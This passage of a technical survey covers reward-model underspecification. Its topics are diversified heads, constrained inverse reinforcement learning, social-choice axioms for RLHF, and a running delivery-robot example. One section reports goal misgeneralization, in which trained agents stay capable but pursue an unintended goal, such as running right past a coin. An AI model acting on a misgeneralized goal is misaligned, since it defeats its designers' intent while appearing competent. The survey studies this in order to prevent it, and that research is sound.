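Here D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and ŷᵢ is the prediction of head i. The second term is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The optional third term keeps the shares of "cow" and "camel" answers close to the expected ones, so that a head can't make the second term zero by answering "cow" every time. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

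Suppose the unlabelled images show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. An animal classifier and a background classifier agree on half of them, and their mutual information is 0. Mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, both for two identical heads and for two heads that always give opposite answers. A head that always contradicts another relies on the same features, so Lee and colleagues ask for independent answers instead of simply rewarding disagreement.

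In the second stage, the developer picks a head. One way is to label the images on which the heads' predictions differ most, and a single image of a cow in the desert may be enough. Labelling random images also works but takes more labels. The developer can also do without new labels by checking which part of the image each head relies on and rejecting a head that relies on the background, which amounts to applying a constraint. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with 4 labels from the new situation than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

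The result depends on the mix of unlabelled images. If these show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal and background classifiers give opposite answers on every image, so the loss penalises the two heads the developer wants. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared this loss with that of D-BAT, a method that does reward disagreement, and found that the performance of both methods depends heavily on the mix and that neither is always best.

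Suppose the robot's operator has unrated records of trips, some with broken boxes, and trains two heads to predict which of two trips raters prefer. Suppose also that damage is unrelated to how the trips compare in parcels and minutes. A head with w = 0 ignores damage, and a head with a strongly negative w decides by damage alone, so their answers are independent and the loss is low. The loss is just as low if the second head has a strongly positive w, so the operator may end up with one candidate that ignores broken boxes and one that rewards them. Adding heads may not help, because the loss is as high for two heads with opposite signs as for two identical ones. The operator would do better to repeat the training from different starting values and keep the heads from every run.

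This method also can't make the heads differ about something that the unlabelled data don't show. If all the recorded trips took place by day, training doesn't push the heads to differ about noise at night.

### Policies that learn a different goal

Policies that fit the same training can pursue different goals later, even when the reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation,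 meaning that the agent stays capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The outcome in CoinRun was consistent across random seeds, so a pool of agents that differ only in their seeds would probably contain none that goes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn the easier goal when two goals earn the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general condition. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in all the training situations, and the paper proves that training can then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new ones.

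Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often. In a maze game, though, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there even after training in which the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around it. The region had to become quite large before they learned to look for the cheese. This is probably because going to the corner carries little penalty when the cheese is nearby, whereas running past a coin in the middle of a level does carry one.

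Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward doesn't determine whether colour or shape should matter, so only the designer can decide.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automatically favours training levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could. An agent that always goes right has high regret when the coin is on the left, so training includes more of those levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward instead can fail, because some levels offer little reward to any agent. The method requires a reward that is correct in the new levels. This is easy to provide for a coin, but the robot's operator doesn't have one. An operator with a simulator can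 still use the idea to fill a pool by training some policies on uniform levels and others on varied ones.

When the reward in the new levels is unknown, the developer can generate several reward functions and ask a person to choose. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with a method they call concept extrapolation. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere without receiving any reward. From the images it collected, the algorithm produced two reward functions that both fit the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then compare an image of success under each and choose one, providing a single bit of information.

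| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximises the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent that uses the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The table shows why the simple rule is needed for comparison. The standard agent gets the coin in most levels, but hardly more often than an agent that runs into it by accident. The human choice seems to add about six points, the difference between the last two rows. Part of the remaining gain may come from extra training on the new levels, which the standard agent did not get.

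The agent still misses the coin in 28% of levels, so Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. Some of them worked at Aligned AI, the company that developed the method. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. They tested it on one game, in which two reward functions were enough.

### Signs that a pool is too narrow

If all the candidates in a pool have the same base model or share a frozen network, they may make the same errors. To check, the operator can have people rate a sample of unfamiliar cases and calculate how strongly the candidates' errors correlate. If a pool of 20 has an effective number of 2 independent candidates, the operator should train the next one from a different base model or on different data, rather than just changing the seed.

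Unanimous agreement is also a warning sign when the data could not have produced it. All the robot candidates with w near 0 choose Z over Y because of their starting values, since the training trips contain no information about damage. The operator can look for this with test cases that vary whatever was constant in the training data, such as damage, road surface and time of day. The operator can also add candidates one at a time and count how many change the preferred trip in at least one test case. If the last ten changed none, ten more of the same kind probably won't either.

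The test cases may be at fault, however. To check them, the operator can train a candidate with a known flaw, such as w = +0.5, and see whether the test cases reveal it. Christian and colleagues tested their measure of how two models differ in a similar way before relying on it. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority and checked whether the measure found those words.

Other shared errors appear only under optimisation, so the operator can train a policy on each candidate and compare the policy's behaviour with the training data. If the share of responses with lists rises from 8% to 50% under most of the candidates, most of them share an error that would not show up in their scores on ordinary responses. For the yogurt question, the operator would count refusals instead.

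If every candidate fails a constraint, the operator has to train new candidates before choosing one. If every candidate passes, they may all be acceptable in that respect, or the constraint may be too weak to separate them.

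## Choosing constraints that separate the candidates

The operator of the delivery robot can train several candidates and use a constraint to choose among them, since the training data give no reason to prefer one. The operator would need a constraint or something similar even with complete knowledge of how people behave and a preference for simple explanations.

### What behaviour and simplicity leave open

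Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias and mistake. A pair of the two fits the person's policy π if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy π perfectly, so more observation would not help. Even then, every reward function fits π, because some planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

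The dispatcher always sends the robot on trip Y (2 parcels in 5 minutes) and never on trip X (3 parcels in 20 minutes). The table gives the split most people would assume for this behavior, followed by three degenerate ones.

| Split | What the dispatcher wants | How the dispatcher decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Parcels, less 0.1 per minute | Picks the trip with the higher reward |
| No preferences | Nothing; every trip is worth 0 | Sends the robot on Y whatever the reward |
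| Every act wanted for itself | 1 for sending the robot on Y, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfect anti-rationality | −1 for sending the robot on Y, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Watching the dispatcher on more streets doesn't help here, because we can build the three degenerate splits in the same way from whatever the dispatcher does on a new street.

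In other problems of this kind, a preference for simple explanations usually helps. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. From any pair that fits, a short instruction recovers the policy: run p on R. From the policy, another short instruction builds each degenerate pair, for example "give 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else". It follows that

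K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If p and R fit the policy, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. If the dispatcher's true w is −2, the reversed reward gives two points for each broken box. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which both readings are sensible. Alice holds a full house and calls a very confident bet from Bob, who can beat her only with four tens. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them.

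Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended split is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to account for how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are mistakes, and their answers can change with the order of the questions. These arguments are plausible but informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture.

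The case against simplicity doesn't depend on that conjecture, since a tie would be enough. The constant c is a more serious weakness in the case. If each extra bit of program length halves a pair's prior probability, a 10-bit difference makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as another, and the choice of programming language can produce such a difference. But nobody has shown that a natural choice of language would favour the intended split. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't remove it either, because a learner can still use one degenerate split in some situations and another in the rest.

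Comparisons have the same ambiguity. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters tend to choose what they like better. A rater with the opposite reward who tends to choose what they like less would produce the same percentages.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that, given a few of these assumptions, the rest could be inferred from data.

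How much the data reveal about the reward function depends on what we assume about the person's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning a task. If we assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best behaviour fades over time, the data reveal the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how the other actions compare. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more probable, we can bound the error in the whole learned reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state.

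A more realistic assumption can also make it harder for the learner to identify the right policy. Most methods assume that people discount rewards by the same factor for each step of delay, but behavioural research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and flatter later. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that demonstrations by such people generally don't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. Keeping the exponential assumption for that reason would be a mistake, because Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of the person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

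One objection is that normative assumptions define people's values instead of discovering them. *Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the difference with two questions. Whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars has a definite answer, even if nobody ever finds it. But who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal Maradona scored with his hand, depends on what we mean by winning, even though everyone knows the relevant facts. According to the post, most proposals for learning human values treat them like the teapot when they are more like the match. Someone who believes in a true reward function will respond to a flaw in the learning procedure by trying to make it more accurate, and may never ask whether it is a good definition of human values.

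The objection is partly right for the robot. The operator can look up what the owner pays in refunds for a broken box, and so can check whether a constraint about refunds is accurate. But how much a customer's disappointment should count may have no answer until somebody decides. For a constraint about disappointment, the better questions are who is entitled to set it and whether they can accept its consequences.

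### Kinds of constraint

Some constraints are only conventions for picking one of several equivalent reward functions. Adding 3 points to every trip doesn't affect the choice between trips, so the operator can fix the zero point by requiring that a trip with no parcels, no minutes and no damage earns 0. All four candidates meet this requirement. A convention makes scores easier to compare, but it can't separate candidates that behave differently.

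Some choices that look like conventions affect what the reward model penalizes. Demonstrations don't determine the rewards of steps that the expert never takes, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms. A developer might set all of these rewards to 0 for simplicity. For the robot, this would make w equal to 0, so there would be no penalty for breaking boxes.

A monotonicity constraint sets the direction of an effect but not its size. "Damage never raises the reward" means that if two trips have the same parcels and minutes, the one with more broken boxes must not score higher. People can agree on this without agreeing on what a box is worth, but it allows w = 0, which ignores damage. Requiring damage to lower the reward rules out w = 0 but still allows w = −0.01, at which the robot would break a box whenever that saved more than six seconds.

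A limit on a trade-off rules out such tiny penalties by comparing two things the owner cares about. If one damaged box outweighs one delivered parcel, then delivering one more parcel and breaking one more box must lower the reward, so 1 + w < 0. The owner only has to know that a box is worth more than one parcel, not its exact value.

No finite w can express an absolute prohibition, because enough extra parcels would still make up for a broken box. At w = −2, three are enough. Developers therefore usually constrain the policy instead of putting the prohibition in the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard from soft constraints by the limit on a policy's average cost. A constraint is hard if the limit equals the lowest possible cost, usually 0. A higher limit makes it soft, and some trips may then exceed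 the limit as long as the average doesn't. With broken boxes as the cost, a limit of 0.1 per trip lets the robot use cobbles that break one box in ten. A limit of 0 rules out every route with any risk of breakage, so if every route has some risk, the robot has to stay at the depot.

Other constraints specify how to combine several people's preferences, or are written principles that developers use in training. The robot has a single owner, who can state requirements one at a time.

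### Known safety costs

Limits on average cost belong to constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here c is a safety cost, such as the number of broken boxes, and ε is the limit.

A penalty in the reward can't always replace a limit. Suppose that at most 5% of boxes may break, and that the robot again chooses between the cobbles, which break 10%, and the safe road, which takes three minutes longer. Leaving out damage, the reward is 0.8 for the cobbles and 0.5 for the road. The best permitted policy takes each route half the time. With a penalty below 3 per broken box, the robot always takes the cobbles, and with a penalty above 3 it always takes the road. At exactly 3 the routes are equally good, so the robot has no reason to split its trips evenly. If each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2 on urgent deliveries,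 the penalty that makes the routes equally good rises to 6, although the safety limit hasn't changed.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that this problem is general. A single penalty that works for two tasks may not exist. Also, if a learner ignores the limit that an expert obeys, the reward function it learns from that expert can have optimal policies that break the limit.

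In constrained inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is instead given the cost and the limit, and infers only the reward. This keeps the learner from mistaking the expert's caution for a preference, but it creates a new ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an expert who chooses between two actions, the second worth 2 points more than the first. Without a limit, this imperfect expert would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a safety limit caps this at 75%, so the expert chooses it exactly that often. A learner that ignores the limit infers a gap of about 1.1 points, while one that knows the limit can conclude only that the gap is at least that large, because an expert with a larger gap would also stop at 75%.

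In general, if such an expert is right at the limit, the reward functions that fit are

R = R₀ + (potential shaping) + ξc, for any ξ ≥ 0

where R₀ is a reward function inferred without the limit. If c counts broken boxes, adding ξc raises w by ξ. The demonstrations therefore put a floor under w but no ceiling over it. A dispatcher who enjoys breaking boxes but obeys the limit may behave exactly like one who doesn't, and the operator needs a constraint such as monotonicity to rule out the first.

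This matters when the streets or the limit change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward is sure to work under slightly different transition probabilities and any other limit only if the data determine it up to a constant. One way to achieve this is to restrict the form of the reward. Let the columns of a matrix Φ hold the features that the reward may use, and let those of Ξ hold the shaping terms and the safety costs. The data determine the reward exactly if

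rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

meaning that no combination of reward features can imitate shaping or a safety cost. If broken boxes appear both as a reward feature and as a safety cost, this condition fails. An operator who sets a damage limit could leave damage out of the reward, but that is right only if the owner doesn't care about damage below the limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with limits on how often the agent could enter two areas. They learned rewards under the limits, then lifted the limits and measured how far the resulting policies fell short of the best one. When the learner knew the limits and used a reward form that met the rank condition, the shortfall was practically zero. It was 0.0017 with a form that didn't meet the condition, and 0.29 and 0.59 for learners that ignored the limits. The learners had the expert's exact behaviour in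 a tiny world, so the test confirms the theory but provides little evidence about noisy data.

If nobody can state the safety cost, a learner can try to infer it too. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods assume the reward is already known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that some earlier methods then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour, which again favours simplicity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost and its limit from people's preferences.

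Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the rewards. It assumes that all the demonstrations are safe and permits only behaviour whose average features are a mixture of those demonstrated. This guarantees safety, and no larger set of policies would do so without further assumptions. Applied to the robot's training trips, the method would forbid all damage, but also a harmless trip that delivers more parcels than any in the data. It could not distinguish a dispatcher who avoided broken boxes from one who simply had smooth floors.

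### Filtering the robot's candidates

The operator can now apply the monotonicity constraint and the trade-off limit to the four candidates without anyone driving any trips, because both checks need only the formula.

| Weight w | Effect of one more broken box | Effect of one more parcel and one more broken box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | passes both |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | passes both |
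| 0 | 0 | +1 | fails the trade-off limit |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | fails both |

The constraint "damage never raises the reward" rules out w = +0.5, and "one damaged box outweighs one delivered parcel" rules out w = 0. The remaining candidates, w = −2 and w = −1.2, rank trips X, Y and Z the same way. But they disagree about whether Y is better than a trip that delivers 5 parcels in 20 minutes and breaks one box. That trip scores 1 with w = −2 and 1.8 with w = −1.2, while Y scores 1.5.

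The trade-off limit alone would have removed w = +0.5, so monotonicity adds nothing for this formula. It could still matter for a neural network, which might penalise the first broken box heavily and reward the second.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact limit. If the owner had said that a box outweighs half a parcel, the same two candidates would have remained. A limit of one and a half parcels would have left only w = −2. A limit of two would have left none, because at w = −2 a box and two parcels cancel out. The owner should therefore think hardest about whether a box is worth more than 1.2 parcels.

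### Testing the constraints themselves

A constraint is useful only if it separates the candidates. Requiring trip Y to score higher than trip X doesn't, because all four candidates already learned this from the data. To find a constraint that does, the operator can start with a choice on which the candidates disagree, such as Y against Z, and ask the owner for the reason behind the right answer. The reason is more useful than the answer because it also applies to trips nobody has thought of yet.

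The constraint should also be independent of the training data. If the operator derives it from the same trips, it will have the same gaps. Refund records or the owner's judgement would be better sources. An independent constraint may contradict the data. For example, if the owner insists on a penalty of at least 0.2 per minute, every candidate fails, because the raters' choices imply a penalty of 0.1. Either the raters don't share the owner's view or the owner hasn't thought it through, and the operator should find out which before training anything else.

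A constraint must be checkable. Nobody can check "Respect customers' property" until someone specifies which trips violate it. "Damage never raises the reward" is precise, and if the reward model is a formula, the operator only has to look at the sign of w. If it is a neural network, the constraint applies to more pairs of trips than anyone could test.

Finally, the constraints must not exclude every candidate. If they do, the pool may be too narrow or the constraints impossible to meet. In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) call it an impasse when no decision satisfies an axiom. "Deliver every parcel and never risk a box" leads to an impasse when the only way to a customer is over the cobbles. Training more candidates would help with a narrow pool but not with an impasse, so the operator should check for contradictions first.

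### Using the same axioms to decide and to judge

An operator might use a set of axioms twice, first to make decisions and later to judge them. Abramowitz and Mattei show that even decisions made by following an axiom may not satisfy it, which they call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox.

In their framework, a decision consists of a situation, a rule and the outcome that the rule gives in that situation. An axiom says which decisions are acceptable, and it may refer to the rule as well as the outcome. Suppose the robot carries either fragile or sturdy loads, and the axiom requires the rule "always take the road" for a fragile load and the rule "always take the cobbles" for a sturdy one. A robot that tries to follow this axiom will send fragile loads by road and sturdy loads over the cobbles. But it is then using a third rule, "match the route to the load", so none of its decisions satisfy the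 axiom.

The distinction matters because a rule also determines what would have happened in other situations. Suppose a customer with a fragile parcel wants a robot that never drives on cobbles, because of the noise. The robot takes the road, and the operator says it followed the rule "always take the road". The route is right, but the customer will wrongly expect the robot to stay off the cobbles tomorrow. A log of loads and routes can't reveal the error, and a model trained only on such a log can't learn the difference.

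Abramowitz and Mattei prove that the paradox can't arise when an axiom fixes a single outcome in every situation and concerns either only the rule or only which outcomes are acceptable in which situations. The operator can therefore avoid the paradox by rewriting the axiom as "fragile loads go by road and sturdy loads go over the cobbles". Their framework covers only deterministic rules and axioms that a decision either satisfies or violates, so it doesn't yet apply to a policy that acts partly at random.

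"Damage never raises the reward" and the trade-off limit concern only the reward function, so the operator can safely use them to choose a candidate and again to audit it later. But the audit has to cover the function the robot uses. Suppose the operator keeps both survivors and scores trips with w = −2 up to three broken boxes and with w = −1.2 beyond that. Three broken boxes then lower the reward by 6 points and four lower it by 4.8, so breaking the fourth box raises the reward, although each survivor passed the check on its own.

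## Axioms from social choice theory

The delivery robot's constraints came from its one owner. When comparisons come from many people who disagree, developers need a way to decide how much each opinion counts. They usually leave this to the learning rule, the procedure that turns comparisons into a reward model. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, evaluate such procedures against axioms, which are properties a procedure should satisfy. A developer can check whether a finished reward model satisfies an axiom, or whether a learning rule satisfies it for every possible set of comparisons.

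Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry learning suits raters who are all making noisy estimates of the same truth. If raters disagree because they have different values, there is no common truth to estimate, and Ge and colleagues consider axioms a better guide.

### Three axioms

Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the reward model ranks the answers that way.

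*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates Pareto optimality and majority consistency with an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. All five prefer red to green, so Pareto optimality requires red to score higher than green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so majority consistency requires the order blue, red, green.

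Bradley–Terry learning ranks red first. If it can give each answer any score, and people compare every pair equally often, it ranks answers by their total number of wins, a voting method called the Borda count. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. This ranking satisfies Pareto optimality but violates majority consistency.

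The third axiom, robustness to clones, requires that adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes the rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that standard reward learning violates it. In their example, 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 30% rank them c, a, b. Because individual choices are noisy, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64%, and c beats a 55%. Each answer's win rates add up to 1.09 for a, 1.00 for b and 0.91 for c, so a gets the highest reward. If someone adds an exact copy of c, the total rises to 1.54 for a and 1.64 for b, because b beats c more often than a does. The highest reward then goes to b, although nobody's preferences have changed.

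### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge and colleagues study rewards that are linear in known features, as the robot's is. They prove that Bradley–Terry learning then violates both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. These violations also occur with many other loss functions, including the hinge and exponential losses, and even when every rater supplies a complete ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains a wrong vector, but that correcting it restores the result.

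The same failure can occur with the robot. Suppose 80% of raters think a parcel is worth 30 extra minutes of driving, and the other 20% think it is worth only one. All of them prefer more parcels and less driving. They compare every pair of the four trips below equally often, and the developers fit a reward of the form αd + βm to the results, where d is the number of parcels and m is the number of minutes.

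| Trip | Parcels | Minutes | Rank for 80% of raters | Rank for 20% of raters | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 2.27 |
| Medium | 6 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1.70 |
| Short | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Quick | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |

The best fit is α = 0.138 and β = 0.043, which rewards the robot for wasting time. Quick delivers the same parcel as Short in one minute less, so every rater prefers Quick, but it gets the lower reward.

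The votes on the other trips cause this. Medium has five more parcels than Short and beats it by 80% to 20%. Long has only one more parcel than Medium but beats it by the same margin. A weight on parcels alone can't produce two similar gaps in reward from such different gaps in parcels. But Long is ten minutes slower than Medium, so a positive weight on minutes improves the fit. The unanimous vote for Quick pushes that weight toward negative values, but only weakly, because Quick and Short differ by a single minute.

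A reward model that could score each trip separately would rank Quick above Short, since Quick wins more comparisons. The violation comes from combining a restricted reward model with a loss that accepts a worse fit on some comparisons for a better fit on others. Requiring extra minutes to lower the reward would also have caught it.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often this happens with real votes. In each election, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. They sampled 500 elections at a time and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to the 2,000 statements, using 768 features from a fixed text-embedding model. The reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the preferences that most but not all of the five people shared.

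Pareto violations therefore seem uncommon in practice, but reversed majorities are frequent. Both figures cover only the comparisons used to fit the reward, so they don't show how it would rank new statements. They also come from a linear reward on frozen features, whereas developers often train the whole network.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

One possible fix is to train only on the majority's choice for each pair. Ge and colleagues show that this achieves majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. But they also prove that if the reward must be linear, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality for some votes. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. If no linear reward agrees with every majority, the rule has to reverse at least one, and that one may be unanimous, because the rule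 doesn't use the size of the majority.

Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore uses both majority and unanimous preferences. It first gives each answer a Copeland score, which is the number of other answers it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top. For first place, it goes through the answers from the highest score down and picks the first one that some linear reward could rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. It fills each later place the same way, keeping the places above it fixed. Checking whether such a reward exists means solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently.

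In the robot example, Long beats all three other trips, Medium beats two, Quick beats one and Short beats none. The larger group of raters has a linear reward that ranks the trips in this order, so the rule returns Long, Medium, Quick, Short.

This determines the ranking but not the reward. Any reward that penalizes extra minutes and values a parcel at more than 10 minutes ranks the four trips the same way. Two such rewards can still differ on whether a new trip with one more parcel and 15 more minutes is better. Bradley–Terry learning uses the vote percentages to estimate such trade-offs, although its estimate here was bad. The new rule discards most of that information, so the operator still has to choose among many rewards.

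The rule also needs at least one linear reward that respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each voter's own ranking comes from a linear reward. As Nasipuri and colleagues note, nobody can test that assumption without collecting complete rankings, and the rule returns nothing when no suitable reward exists. For 2,000 answers, the rule may have to solve about two million linear programs.

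Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each answer's linear score and keep the corrections as small as possible. The corrected scores always satisfy both axioms, but new answers have no correction and can be scored only with the linear part. A version of the method that also penalises the linear part for violating the axioms reduced the reversals to 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences. Both figures are better than Bradley–Terry's, as expected, since the method was designed to reduce them.

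### Principles as voters

Pareto optimality seldom applies with thousands of raters, because they rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think it matters more when the voters are a few written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses such principles to guide comparisons between a language model's responses. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so "be helpful" counts as a vote for the more helpful response. Pareto optimality then means that a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another must not receive a higher reward.

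In this framework, each response is a point in a space of features and each principle is a direction in that space. The further a response lies in the direction of helpfulness, the more helpful it is. This is a simplification, based on evidence that language models represent some concepts in roughly this way.

More flexible reward models can still violate these axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both, and that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can violate Pareto optimality, given suitable limits on their weights. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

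These results are about the worst case. The polynomial counterexample needs k(k + 1) + 2 answers for a reward of degree k, or 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A flexible model may satisfy the axiom on a given dataset, but flexibility doesn't guarantee that it will on every dataset.

They obtain their positive result by changing the data while keeping the reward linear. The difference between the two responses in a comparison gives it a direction and a length in the feature space. Bradley–Terry learning satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, and at least two principles point in different directions. This holds even for responses that nobody has compared, which Ge and colleagues' rule doesn't guarantee. Uniform directions without equal lengths are not enough, and majority consistency can fail even when both conditions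 hold.

The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* described uniform coverage as a way to restore "the axiomatic guarantees". The revised paper claims only that uniform coverage restores one axiom in an idealised setting. The earlier negative finding therefore still holds and now applies to more kinds of reward model, but it no longer implies that developers must abandon their usual training method.

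Changing the data can help. In the robot example, if raters compare Quick with Short three times as often as any other pair, the weight on minutes becomes negative and the violation disappears, but twice as often is not enough. It is hard to know which comparisons to add. Uniform coverage would avoid having to choose, but what counts as uniform depends on the units. Measuring time in hours instead of minutes changes the length of every comparison between the four trips, and the direction of all except Quick against Short. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a feature space has any meaningful standard for rebalancing data.

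### Weighting near-copies

Procaccia and colleagues achieve robustness to clones by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. They give each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. If someone adds a near-copy, the original and the copy roughly split the original's weight, and the other weights change little. In the example with a, b and c, the two copies of c count about as much as one, so a stays first.

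Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris, using a small OpenAI model to write the descriptions and to play three types of rater. When they added near-copies, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art under standard learning, but the averages hardly changed under the weighted rule. The test covers one prompt with simulated raters, and they say it doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

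Near-copies are sometimes the answers that matter most. Quick and Short are almost the same trip, but only the comparison between them shows clearly that people dislike delay. If the operator lets them share a third of the total weight and gives Medium and Long a third each, the learned reward for each extra minute rises from 0.04 to 0.09, which makes the violation of Pareto optimality worse. This one constructed case doesn't prove that the two axioms conflict in general, but an operator who adds clone weights should then recheck the unanimous preferences.

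### Conflicts between the axioms

The clearest proven conflict is Ge and colleagues' result that linear rules can't satisfy Pareto optimality if they use only the direction of each majority. They also found that adapting known voting rules to linear rewards can make the rules lose their good properties. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual preferences. Its linear version keeps separability, an axiom about consistency between the results for separate groups and for everyone together, but violates Pareto optimality. Requiring Pareto optimality makes it lose separability. Another rule might still satisfy both.

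Majority consistency also conflicts with giving minorities some influence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule meant to represent groups in proportion to their size, and finds that it violates majority consistency at every finite setting of its main parameter. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable. With two groups and uniform data, it requires the reward to follow the larger group entirely, so the result jumps from one group's view to the other's when one group's share passes 50%. In many applications, a compromise would be better.

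Majority consistency also requires nothing when no ranking agrees with every majority, as in the example where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work suggesting that such cycles are almost certain in large collections of preferences. It also cites a proof that standard learning satisfies majority consistency when only one person labels each comparison, but the majority on each pair is then only that person's opinion.

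### What the axioms leave undecided

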